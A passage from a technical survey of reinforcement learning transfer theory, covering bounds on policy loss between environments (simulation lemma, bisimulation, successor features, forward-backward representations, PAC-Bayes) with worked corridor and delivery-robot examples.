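For the corridor, this bound is 0.595, much closer to the true change of 0.539 than 0.9 is. No bound that depends only on ξtr and H can be better, because the corridor's value would change by exactly this amount if it never failed in the source and failed with probability ξtr per step in the target.

In the discounted setting with equal rewards, Lobel and Parr's bound is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ξtr)).

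With γ = 0.99 and ξtr = 0.009, values range from 0 to 100, the older bound is 89, and the newer bound is 47. With γ = 0.999 and the same ξtr, values range from 0 to 1,000, the older bound is about 9,000, and the newer bound is 900.

For very small mismatches the two bounds are nearly equal, and Lobel and Parr prove that the older bound is the best possible linear approximation. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as a reason to change what engineers optimise when they train a simulator, since a sharper analysis of the lemma would gain little.

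Doubling the improved bound gives 1.19 for the corridor, which is still vacuous. In this example, knowing where the environments differ helps more than a sharper inequality. If the engineer also knows that the two buildings differ only in the corridor, then the detour is worth 0.6 in the target, the corridor is worth at least 0.905 − 0.595 = 0.310, and the robot can lose at most 0.29. The true loss is 0.234.

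### Weighting the mismatch by the states visited

The lemma uses the largest mismatch at any state and action, including those that the policy never reaches. In a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson states the lemma as an exact equation instead. For a finite horizon and equal rewards, the equation is

V(π, S) − V(π, T) = Σₕ E[ Σ (P_S(s′ | sₕ, aₕ) − P_T(s′ | sₕ, aₕ)) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ].

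The inner sum runs over next states s′, the expectation is over the states and actions that π visits in S, and Vₕ₊₁ is the remaining value of π in T. A difference in transition probabilities matters only if π reaches the state where it occurs and the possible next states differ in value.

The remaining value in T is usually unknown. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces it with its maximum and still weights by visits. Up to a constant, the discounted bound becomes 1/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model. The agent can sample these visits without entering the target.

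In the corridor, the weighting only lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.857, because the robot nearly always reaches the far end in the source. Weighting by visits in the target would give 0.571, since the robot is less likely to survive there long enough to reach the later mismatches, but this requires more knowledge of the target. The weighting helps much more when the environments differ mainly in places the policy avoids; for example, the weighted bound is exactly 0 for a policy that takes the detour.

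This refinement has a drawback for transfer because the loss also depends on how the value of τ, the target's best policy, changes between the environments. Since τ is unknown, the states it visits are too. A full guarantee therefore needs either a limit on the mismatch everywhere or an assumption that the data cover the states τ would reach.

### Bisimulation metrics

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced bisimulation metrics for MDPs in 2004. As Lobel and Parr note, these metrics combine differences in rewards and transitions into one number, and can compare environments with entirely different state spaces. In the usual form, the distance between a source state s and a target state t is

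d(s, t) = maxₐ { |r_S(s, a) − r_T(t, a)| + γ·W(P_S(· | s, a), P_T(· | t, a)) }.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It uses d itself as the distance between next states, so the definition of d is circular. An algorithm can still compute d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and reapplying the definition until the values converge.

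Castro and Precup applied bisimulation to policy transfer in 2010. An action's optimal values in s and t differ by at most d(s, t), so a simple transfer method gives each target state the best action of its nearest source state. The optimal value of this action in the target is at least V*_S(s) − d(s, t), and V*_S(s) is at least V*_T(t) − d(s, t), where V* is the optimal value of a state. Copying an action therefore loses at most 2d(s, t), and the total loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest distance between a target state and its match.

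The metric accounts for later rewards, so it can be much more accurate than the simulation lemma. Without discounting, the distance between the two starting states in the corridor example is 0.539, which equals the true change in the corridor's value. The loss bound is still twice that, or 1.08.

Bisimulation metrics take a lot of computation. Each update solves a separate transport problem for every pair of states and every action, which comes to 4 million problems per update for two environments with 1,000 states each and 4 actions. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2021) notes that a metric of this kind, proposed by Song and colleagues in 2016, also requires complete knowledge of both MDPs. With that knowledge, one could find the target's best policy directly by running Bellman backups.

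### A distance that an agent can estimate while it learns

Lecarpentier and colleagues wanted a distance that an agent could use before it had fully explored the target. In their setting, an agent meets a series of environments with the same states and actions. For a new environment M and an earlier one N, they define the mismatch at a state and action as

D(s, a) = |r_M(s, a) − r_N(s, a)| + γ Σ V*_N(s′) · |P_M(s′ | s, a) − P_N(s′ | s, a)|,

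where the sum runs over next states s′. A difference in the probability of reaching a worthless state thus counts for nothing. The total distance d(s, a) adds the mismatches that may follow:

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ Σ P_M(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ d(s′, a′).

This has the form of a Bellman backup with mismatches in place of rewards, so ordinary planning methods can solve it. Swapping M and N may give a different number. Lecarpentier and colleagues take the smaller number, Δ(s, a), and prove that the optimal action values in the two environments differ by at most this amount.

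They use this result to speed up learning in a new algorithm, LRMax, which modifies Brafman and Tennenholtz's RMax algorithm. RMax assigns every action the highest conceivable value until the agent has tried it a set number of times. This optimism makes the agent explore, but also makes it try many poor actions. LRMax replaces the highest conceivable value with the action's value in an earlier environment plus Δ, wherever that is lower.

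Suppose a robot has learned in a building where the corridor fails with probability 0.01 per step and is worth 0.366. In a new building, the detour is worth 0.6. If the corridor's failure probability there could be as low as 0.001, the upper limit on its value is 0.366 + 0.539 = 0.905, so the robot should try the corridor. If the robot knows that the probability is at least 0.006, the limit is 0.548, which is less than the detour's 0.6, so the robot need never enter the corridor.

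The method's protection against negative transfer comes from using source knowledge only as an upper limit. As long as the limit is not below the true value, the agent never wrongly rules out a good action. Lecarpentier and colleagues show that their estimated limit is valid with high probability. The number of samples in their bound is proportional to

S · (number of state–action pairs whose upper limit is at least V*(s) − ε) / (ε³(1−γ)³),

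ignoring logarithms. For plain RMax the number in brackets is S·A, the total number of pairs, so the bound for LRMax is never worse. This is a guarantee about the number of samples in the worst case. It does not ensure that transfer helps, or that every individual run goes better than it would have without it.

At first, the agent knows nothing about the new environment and has to assume the largest possible mismatch at each state-action pair. This mismatch can be as high as (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is more than the range of values, so there is no useful transfer. The agent therefore needs either some exploration or prior knowledge that the environments are close. It can also estimate the largest mismatch from earlier environments, but it may have seen too few to do so safely.

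In an experiment on an 11 × 11 grid, the tasks differed in the rewards at three goal cells and in the probability of slipping. The agent spent 2,000 episodes on each of 15 successive tasks drawn from a set of five. LRMax benefited from transfer from the second task onwards, while an earlier method, MaxQInit, did not benefit until the twelfth. A combination of the two methods did best. Tighter prior limits on the mismatch made learning faster, and LRMax never did worse than RMax.

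The computing time grows with S³A² times the number of earlier environments and the effective horizon. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 earlier environments and an effective horizon of 100, this product is about 16 trillion, which restricts the method to small environments.

All of these methods can be applied to the drop in the corridor's value between the original source and target, which is 0.539.

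| Method | Bound on the change | What one must know about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma | 0.9 | Largest mismatch anywhere |
| Mismatch weighted by visits in the source | 0.857 | Mismatch at the states visited in the source |
| Overlap | 0.595 | Largest mismatch anywhere |
| Mismatch weighted by visits in the target | 0.571 | Mismatches and how often the policy meets them in the target |
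| Bisimulation metric | 0.539 | All rewards and transition probabilities |
| Distance Δ of Lecarpentier and colleagues | 0.539 | All rewards and transition probabilities, or upper limits on the mismatches |

### Smooth dynamics and linearisation

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. Suppose both environments are deterministic and a robot's motor is 1% stronger in the target than in the simulator. After one step, the robot is a millimetre away from where it would be in the simulator. The two next states are different, so the total variation distance is 1 and the simulation lemma's bound is vacuous.

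The Wasserstein distance in this example is only a millimetre. Using it in a bound requires assuming that nearby states lead to similar outcomes. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) proves a bound of this kind and uses it to study a robot that trains with a physical parameter, such as friction or mass, set to c₀ and has to work with it set to c.

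Their method assumes that the agent knows how each reward and next state would change with the parameter. In a deterministic environment where action a leads from s to f(s, a; c₀), they approximate the next state for a nearby c by

f(s, a; c₀) + (∂f/∂c)·(c − c₀).

The agent trains on these adjusted transitions and receives c as an input, so it can learn different behaviour for different settings without visiting them. For any fixed policy that varies smoothly with the state, Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in its action values is at most a constant times |c − c₀|², where c₀ is the training setting. If the error is at most δ for all such policies, a policy that is ε-optimal in the approximate environments is within 2δ + 2ε of optimal in the real ones, provided the real ones have a comparably smooth near-optimal policy.

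For the corridor, this approximation is exact because the transition probabilities are linear in the failure probability p. A robot that knew p could compute (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ and switch to the detour at the right point. Linearising the value instead of the transitions would give a corridor value of about 0.09 at p = 0.01, far below the true value of 0.366.

The theorems hold only under demanding conditions. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two nearby states or actions, and let K be the largest factor by which the policy can increase the distance between states when it maps them to actions. The basic bound requires γ < 1/(L(1 + K)). If both factors are 1, γ must be below 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of less than two steps. With γ = 0.99, L(1 + K) must be below about 1.01. The theorem for random transitions requires an even stricter condition.

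The experiments gave better results than these conditions might suggest. In a small grid world with γ = 0.9, where exact calculation was possible, the error grew with the square of the distance, as predicted. In simulated control tasks, the method usually beat ordinary training, which uses a single setting. It often performed about as well as domain randomisation, which trains in many nearby settings and so has real data from them. There were exceptions. For example, ordinary training did best when a simulated cheetah had to run much faster than in training. Chapman and colleagues note that their practical algorithm covers only deterministic transitions and assumes that the agent fully observes both state and context.

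*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) makes similar smoothness assumptions for agents that act on camera images. The target environment may have a different background or colours and slightly different dynamics. The bound has separate terms for differences in the starting state, the dynamics and the features that the neural network computes from each image. The terms for the starting state and the dynamics contain νᵗ, where ν is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If ν = 1.05, a small initial difference can grow about 130-fold in 100 steps. The term for the features has no such factor, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that keeping the features stable matters most.

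The experiments support this conclusion, but the bound is weaker evidence for it. The derivation of the feature term compares rewards along the same sequence of states with and without the visual change. In practice, a changed image can lead to a different action and therefore to different later states, which is how errors compound.

### When similar environments are still hard

We might also use the distance between environments to identify when it is easy to find one policy for many of them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar studied this in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021). The learner has to find a policy that is close to optimal in expectation over environments drawn from a distribution D. They define two conditions, both using the limits ξr and ξtr from the simulation lemma.

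- **Weak Proximity:** some single policy is within α of optimal in every environment, starting from the initial state.
- **Strong Proximity:** some single policy is within α of optimal in every environment, starting from any state.

Malik and colleagues illustrate Weak Proximity with a robot that has to reach any one of several goals. One goal is the same in every task, and the others vary. The route from the starting point to the shared goal is optimal in every task, but if the robot leaves that route, the best way to continue may depend on the task.

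If ξr and ξtr are much smaller than 1/H, the simulation lemma implies that any policy has nearly the same value in all the environments. Finding a good policy is then easy, because the learner can solve one environment and use the resulting policy in the others. The corridor, with ξtr = 0.9/H, is already near the 1/H threshold.

Once the differences are of order 1/H, the problem can become exponentially hard, even under Weak Proximity with α = 0. Malik and colleagues prove that some distributions require on the order of min{Aᴴ, 2ᵈ} queries to come within 1/4 of the best policy with probability at least one half, where A is the number of actions, d is the number of features, and each query samples the result of one action. The bound holds even if the learner has a generative model and can draw new environments from D without using queries. In these distributions, each environment is easy to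 solve on its own and has an optimal policy that is linear in the features.

The proof uses a binary tree of depth H, shared by all the environments.

1. Each action leads deterministically to one of two branches. One end state, s*, is chosen at random, and the learner does not know which it is.
2. Halfway down, the tree divides into 2^(H/2−1) subtrees, each with exponentially many end states of its own.
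3. In environment i, the path to the i-th end state of every subtree carries rewards, except in the subtree that contains s*. There, the path to s* carries rewards in every environment.
4. The rewards begin some way below the halfway level. Each is slightly more than 2/H, and a complete path adds up to 1.

A learner that faces only one environment can search the upper levels of any subtree until it finds the first reward, then follow the rewards down to an end state. This takes on the order of Hᵏ queries, where the constant k ≥ 3 sets how far down the rewards begin. But the path is almost certainly useless in other environments, because each end state other than s* carries a full reward in only one of exponentially many environments. The average value of such a path is at most 2/H, while the path to s* has value 1 in every environment. To find s*, the learner has to search the subtree that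 contains it, and nothing in the other subtrees indicates which one that is.

With H = 100 and k = 3, solving one environment takes about two million queries, and each reward is about 0.034. The state s* could lie in any of more than 500 trillion subtrees. The features do not help, because Malik and colleagues use nearly perpendicular random vectors, as Du and colleagues did in their tree construction.

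The theorem states an exponent of H for two actions, but the construction has only about 2^(H/2) subtrees to search, and checking each one takes a polynomial number of queries. The argument therefore seems to support an exponent of H/2, though the problem is exponentially hard with either exponent.

Malik and colleagues extend the result to environments with the same rewards and slightly different transitions. In their second construction, which resembles the corridor, a tree of choices leads to many corridors, each H/2 steps long with a reward of 1 at the end. In most corridors, each step leads to failure with probability 10/H, so the robot gets through less than 1% of the time. One corridor is safe in every environment, but which others are safe depends on the environment. Finding the corridor that is always safe takes exponentially many queries, even though no transition probability differs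 between environments by more than order 1/H.

The same constructions limit how much an agent can gain from training before it adapts to a new environment. The agent could solve the new environment from scratch in about A·Hᵏ queries, so training is only worthwhile if it reduces that number. Malik and colleagues prove that a substantial reduction can require exponentially many queries during training. They also conclude that any feature mapping that would make generalisation easy must be hard to find in the worst case.

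This is consistent with the result of Chapman and colleagues. Their agent observes which environment it is in and knows how the dynamics vary with the context, so it can choose a different behaviour for each environment. In the tree, the same policy must be used in every environment, and the rewards in one environment give little information about those in another.

### A sufficient condition and the remaining gap

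Strong Proximity makes the problem tractable if all the environments share the same deterministic transitions, though their rewards may differ by any amount. Malik and colleagues also assume that the learner can efficiently estimate the optimal value from any state of any one environment to within β.

Their algorithm builds a fixed sequence of actions, one step at a time. At each step it samples n environments and replays the actions chosen so far, which lead to the same state in all of them. It then tries every possible next action, and adds the immediate reward to the estimated optimal value of the resulting state. The action with the highest average over the n environments becomes the next in the sequence. With

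n = (H²/ε²)·ln(2HA/δ),

the average value of the final policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

ε + 3αH + 3βH

of the best possible. The algorithm needs no generative model, since the agent starts every episode from the initial state.

The algorithm averages the optimal values of the environments, and different environments may need different policies to reach those values. In the tree, every subtree contains a path worth 1 in each environment, so all the subtrees look equally good on average. The algorithm would probably enter the wrong subtree, where no single path works in most environments. Strong Proximity rules this out by requiring one policy to do well from every state in all the environments, including states the optimal path never visits.

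The number of samples is polynomial but large. With H = 100, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 9 million environments for each of the 100 steps. The guarantee also depends on α and β being much smaller than 1/H. With H = 100, setting both to 0.001 already adds 0.6 to the possible loss.

Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable. Malik and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, errors of β in the value estimates can cause a loss of βH, up to a logarithmic factor. They suspect that the dependence on α is also necessary, but have not proved it.

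Malik and colleagues conclude that a condition both necessary and sufficient for efficient generalisation must lie between Weak and Strong Proximity, unless one makes stronger assumptions about how easy each environment is to solve. They describe the positive theorem as "several steps removed from the practice of RL", and it does not cover transitions that are random or differ between environments, as they do in the corridor. The theorem does show that a limit on the difference in rewards is not necessary for efficient generalisation, and the lower bound shows that a limit of order 1/H is not sufficient.

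## Bounds when only the reward changes

If two environments have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards, what the agent has learned in one about how its actions change the state also holds in the other. For example, a delivery robot does not have to relearn the layout of a building when the rewards for its deliveries change.

When only the reward changes, ξtr = 0, and the simulation lemma limits the loss from using the source's best policy to 2ξr/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, a reward difference of 0.001 can lower the return by at most 0.2, compared with 19.8 for an equal mismatch in the transition probabilities. The agent can also do better than reusing a single old policy, because it can calculate what each old policy would earn under the new reward without running any of them again.

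### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of d features φ(s, a, s′), for instance whether the robot has just picked up an object of a certain kind. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features,

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w,

so that the weights w define the task. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features that it will collect on average:

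ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

where the agent starts with action a in state s and then follows π. Since the reward is linear in the features, the value of an action is the inner product

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

The dynamics affect only ψ, and the task affects only w. An agent can learn ψ with ordinary Bellman backups, using the features in place of the reward. When the reward changes, the agent needs only the new w, which it can find by regressing observed rewards on the features.

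In the corridor example, let one feature mark arrival through the corridor and another mark arrival by the detour. Without discounting, the successor features in the source are (0.905, 0) for the corridor policy and (0, 1) for the detour policy. The original weights (1, 0.6) give the earlier values of 0.905 and 0.6. If the reward for the detour rises to 0.95, the detour policy's value rises to 0.95 while the corridor policy's stays at 0.905, so the robot can switch routes without making another trip.

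### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose the agent has stored n policies with their successor features. For a new w, it can compute the value Q^πᵢ(s, a) of every action under every stored policy. Generalised policy improvement then picks, in each state, the action with the highest of these values:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a).

Different stored policies may supply the highest value in different states. If the estimated values are off by at most ε, Barreto and colleagues prove that

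Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1−γ).

Without estimation errors, the proof has three steps.

1. Let Qmax(s, a) be the highest value of action a in state s under any stored policy.
2. Apply one Bellman backup for the new policy to Qmax. In the next state, the new policy takes the action with the highest Qmax, which is worth at least as much as what any stored policy would do there. The backup therefore never lowers Qmax.
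3. Repeated backups converge to Q^π, so Q^π is at least Qmax everywhere.

With errors, each backup can lower the estimate by up to (1+γ)ε, which adds up to (1+γ)ε/(1−γ) over all the backups. The starting estimate may also be off by ε, for a total of up to 2ε/(1−γ).

### The loss relative to the best policy

The new policy may match every stored policy and still be far from the best one for the new task. The transfer theorem of Barreto and colleagues limits this gap:

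Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1−γ) · (φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

Here φmax is the length of the longest feature vector, and wⱼ is the weight vector for which stored policy j is optimal. The proof combines two earlier results. Policy j loses at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest difference between its own reward and the new one, and that difference is at most φmax·‖w − wⱼ‖. Generalised policy improvement then does at most 2ε/(1−γ) worse than policy j.

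The factor 2/(1−γ) applies to both terms. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem but omits the factor from the term for the error in the successor features, where it is needed. If the values of two actions are each off by ε, the agent may choose an action that is 2ε worse than the best, and it may repeat the mistake at every step.

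With γ = 0.9, the factor is 20. Suppose a robot delivers letters and parcels, and the features count how many of each it delivers in a step. It can deliver either one letter (1, 0) or one parcel (0, 1) by hand. With a trolley, it delivers an average of 0.7 of each (0.7, 0.7). It must first spend a step fetching the trolley, and it puts the trolley away whenever it delivers by hand. The longest feature vector has length 1. The robot has stored three policies, and the new weights are (0.6, 0.6).

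| Weights of the stored task | What its best policy does | Successor features from the start | Value under the new weights | Distance to the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Letters by hand | (10, 0) | 6 | 0.72 |
| (0, 1) | Parcels by hand | (0, 10) | 6 | 0.72 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | Letters by hand | (10, 0) | 6 | 0.36 |

The nearest stored task is at a distance of 0.36, so the loss is at most 20 × 0.36 = 7.2. This bound is almost vacuous, because the best policy, which fetches the trolley, earns only 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56. Every stored policy would put the trolley away again, so fetching it appears to waste a step, and the robot keeps working by hand for a value of 6. The actual loss is therefore 7.56 − 6 = 1.56.

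If the robot started with the trolley in its hands, using it once and then reverting to a stored policy would be worth 0.84 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.24, more than the 6 from following the stored policy immediately. The robot would then use the trolley at every step and earn 8.4, more than any stored policy earns. Generalised policy improvement can thus find a better behaviour that is one unfamiliar action away, but may miss one that takes two in a row.

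A fourth stored policy, for the weights (0.5, 0.5), would cut the bound to 2.8 and the actual loss to zero. Errors of 0.1 in the estimated values would add 2 to either bound.

Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of tasks with stored policies. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 for all weights between 0 and 1 requires every new task to lie within 0.025 of one with a stored policy. A grid of 841 policies is enough for two features, but ten features would need more than four quadrillion, even with a perfect arrangement.

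The method did far better in experiments than one would expect from these numbers. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects of three kinds, whose rewards changed at random for each of 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8.

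### Rewards that the features cannot express

The theorem assumes that the new reward is exactly linear in the features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, removed this assumption. Let r be any new reward, r̂ a nearby reward that the features can express, and rⱼ the reward of stored task j. The loss is then at most

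2/(1−γ) · (‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε),

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference at any state and action. The extra term, ‖r − r̂‖, measures how far the new reward is from the rewards that the features can express. If it is small, performance degrades gradually. But suppose the features are the same for two places, and only one of them now carries a reward of 1. Any r̂ must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two places. With γ = 0.9 this adds at least 10 to the bound, which is the whole range of possible values.

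Barreto and colleagues also show that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features. Each policy's successor features are then its action values in the earlier tasks, which are enough to compute its action values for any new reward that is a weighted sum of the old ones.

The choice of features matters a lot in practice. In the tests of *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), successor features worked reliably only when the underlying features were built from functions that vary slowly along the environment's transitions. They could fail even when the learned representation was as sensible as map coordinates.

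### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, wanted to avoid choosing features in advance. They start from the successor measure M^π(s, a, s′, a′), the discounted number of times that policy π will on average visit state s′ and take action a′ there, after starting with a in s. For any reward r,

Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′, a′) · r(s′, a′).

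The agent learns a forward function F(s, a, z) and a backward function B(s′, a′), each of which returns d numbers. A vector z, also of d numbers, selects one policy π_z from a family. Two conditions must hold for every z:

M^π_z(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′),

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z,

where ρ is the distribution of states and actions in the training data. Training needs no rewards. When a reward r arrives, the agent averages r(s, a)·B(s, a) over the data to get a vector z_r, and then follows the policy π_z with z = z_r.

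Substituting the first condition into the formula for Q^π shows that the value of an action under the chosen policy is F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. By the second condition, the policy always takes the action that maximises this value. It is therefore greedy with respect to its own values, and any such policy is optimal.

If both conditions hold exactly, the chosen policy is optimal for every bounded reward. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in any finite environment if d is at least the number of state–action pairs. For an approximate solution, let ε be the average error of F·B over the data, in the worst case over starting states and actions. The loss is then at most

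3ε · max|r| / (1−γ).

The predicted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so a 1% error means ε = 0.01/(1−γ). If rewards are between 0 and 1, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 3, where the maximum possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 300, which exceeds the maximum possible return of 100.

Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from errors in the reward. Estimating z_r from N sampled rewards adds a loss of order √(d/N), so a larger representation needs more reward samples. If B is fixed and F is the best match for it, the chosen policy is optimal for the part of the reward that B can express. The loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in the remaining part, much as for successor features. All these guarantees assume that the training data already cover the environment, so they do not address exploration.

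### How large the representation must be

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact solution also requires d to be at least the number of state–action pairs. This is because the successor measure of any policy, written as a matrix, has full rank, while the product of F and B has rank at most d. An 11 × 11 grid with four actions needs 484 dimensions, and a continuous environment needs infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values. These errors are consistent with the bound of Touati and Ollivier, which grows in proportion to the largest reward.

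A single finite representation cannot handle all rewards exactly unless it is as large as the environment, but a restricted set of rewards may need far fewer dimensions. Touati and Ollivier show that 2n dimensions suffice for reaching any chosen cell of an n-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In their experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough to navigate in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With 25 dimensions in a small maze, the agent often stopped next to its goal because the representation blurred the reward.

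It is also unclear whether forward-backward training finds a good solution. The usual convergence proof for Bellman backups relies on each backup shrinking the distance between any two estimates by a factor of γ. Zheng and colleagues prove that this property does not hold for forward-backward training, because the policy changes whenever F changes. Their proof does not rule out convergence, which remains an open problem. In a test environment with only three states, errors remained after 100,000 training steps.

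Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, fits the successor measure of the fixed policy that collected the data and improves that policy once for each new reward. In the same environment, its errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. Across ten harder domains, it scored on average 1.4 times as high as the original method. But a single improvement is not guaranteed to produce an optimal policy. For example, if the data came from the delivery robot working by hand, the robot would still not fetch the trolley after one improvement.

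In the same experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the original method, forward-backward representations, beat all the other existing methods in only two of the ten domains. This weakens the earlier finding in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that these representations did best "across the board".

Two other papers question the objective itself. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that forward-backward features have "no reason to be optimal" when the likely tasks are known, since the features could then be optimised for those tasks. It also notes that the approach assumes a fully known reward at test time. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers goals that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting everything equally often. The optimality theorem does not cover such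 goals. In a counterexample with a single state, the best policy acts uniformly at random, but the method may return a policy that always takes the same action.

### Errors in what the agent has learned

The theorems take the error ε as given, and keeping it small is a separate problem. Di Ventura and colleagues measured the sources of loss in a grid world with 104 states. They compared stored successor features, forward-backward representations and universal successor features, which use one function of w in place of a list of stored policies. The total errors were similar in size but had different causes. Stored successor features did poorly when none of the stored policies suited the new task. Universal successor features did not require a search through stored policies, but they had larger learning errors because a single function had to cover all tasks. Forward-backward representations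 had no explicit reward error, and most of their loss came from the limited rank of F·B.

Poor data can make the learned values badly wrong. Jeen found that the values predicted by forward-backward representations rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, although the resulting policies earned little reward. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from a simple maze's dataset. The standard method overestimated the values of the missing actions and failed both tasks, while a variant that lowers the values of unseen actions completed both. With data like these, the agent has no easy way to check the assumption that ε is small.

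### Carrying over the reward when the dynamics change

Successor features depend on the environment's dynamics. The corridor policy has successor features of (0.905, 0) in the source but (0.366, 0) in the target. A robot that reuses the source features in the target still takes the corridor. Refitting the reward weights does not help, because they have not changed.

In such a case it may be better to carry over the reward and plan again. If nobody has written the reward down, inverse reinforcement learning can infer it from an expert's behaviour. The answer is never unique, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore estimate the whole set of rewards that could explain the expert. Every such reward has the form

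rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Aₕ(s, a),

where V is a possible value function and A is a penalty of zero or more on actions that the expert never takes.

Within one environment, an estimated reward r̂ is safe to plan with if it never exceeds the true reward r and some near-optimal policy has almost the same value under both. If these two values differ by at most ε, the best policy for r̂ falls short of the optimal value by at most ε plus the near-optimal policy's own shortfall. This is because the true value of the best policy for r̂ is at least its value under r̂, which is at least the near-optimal policy's value under r̂. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both conditions with a polynomial number of demonstrations, provided the data cover the relevant states, and prove a nearly matching lower bound.

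The guarantee extends to a target with different transition probabilities if the target is sufficiently similar to the source. Some such assumption is necessary because the formula for r contains the source's transition probabilities P. A reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in the source may make a different policy optimal in the target.

In the corridor example, planning with an inferred reward can do better than copying the expert, but it can also do no better. Suppose an expert in the source always takes the corridor, and an observer sets the reward for arriving through the corridor to 1. Any detour reward up to 0.905 is then consistent with the expert's choice. If the observer infers 0.6, a robot that plans again in the target correctly takes the detour, whereas a robot that copies the expert loses 0.234. If the observer infers 0.2, the planning robot also takes the corridor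 and loses the same amount. More demonstrations in the source cannot show which reward is right, because the expert would take the corridor under either.

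## Bounds on average performance in unseen environments

The bounds in the last two sections require some description of the target, such as its reward or how far its transition probabilities are from the source's. A company that sells cleaning robots to thousands of households has no such description of any particular home, but it may have a sample of homes to train in. If the sample and the customers' homes come from the same distribution D, the company can bound the robot's average performance in homes where it was not trained, without measuring any distance between environments.

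### Each environment as one data point

The supervised learning bounds fail within a single MDP largely because the policy influences which states the agent sees next. It does not influence which environment the agent meets, however, and each episode can be summarized by one number, its total reward or cost. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) use these two facts in *PAC-Bayes Control* to translate policy learning into supervised learning.

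| Supervised learning | Policy learning |
|---|---|
| An input, such as an email | An environment |
| A prediction rule | A policy, which turns an environment into a sequence of states and actions |
| The loss on that input | The cost of the whole episode, between 0 and 1 |

The states within an episode still depend on one another, but the scores from different training environments are independent, which is all that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The uniform convergence bound therefore carries over unchanged. With N training environments and a finite set Π of policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

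|average value over D − average value in training| ≤ √( ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2N) ).

For a million policies, 1,000 environments and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 17.5 and the bound is √(17.5/2000), or about 0.09. The policy with the best training average is within about 0.19 of the best policy in the set, because each policy's training average may be off by about 0.09. The horizon does not appear in the formula as long as total reward stays between 0 and 1.

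The number of episodes does not appear in the bound either. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the learner can compute the cost of any policy in any training environment, for instance by simulation. Trying a million policies in 1,000 environments takes a billion episodes. Their obstacle simulator takes 0.01 seconds per episode, so this would take about 116 days on one processor. The agent still observes only the rewards of the actions it took, so the reduction helps most when episodes are easy to run and environments are scarce.

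In the corridor example, suppose the safer and more dangerous kinds of building are equally common in D, and the robot's designers sample 100 buildings. They will choose the corridor if at least 44 are of the safer kind. There is about a 10% chance that fewer are, in which case they will choose the detour and lose 0.035 on average.

### Finding a good policy without trying them all

Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids testing policies one at a time. They call it OMERM, for optimistic model-based empirical risk minimisation.

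1. Draw N environments from D.
2. In each one, estimate the rewards and transition probabilities by counting, and add a bonus for each action that shrinks as the agent tries it more often.
3. Choose the policy whose value, including these bonuses, has the highest average over the N environments.
4. Run this policy for one episode in every environment, update the counts and return to step 2. After K rounds, output one of the K policies at random.

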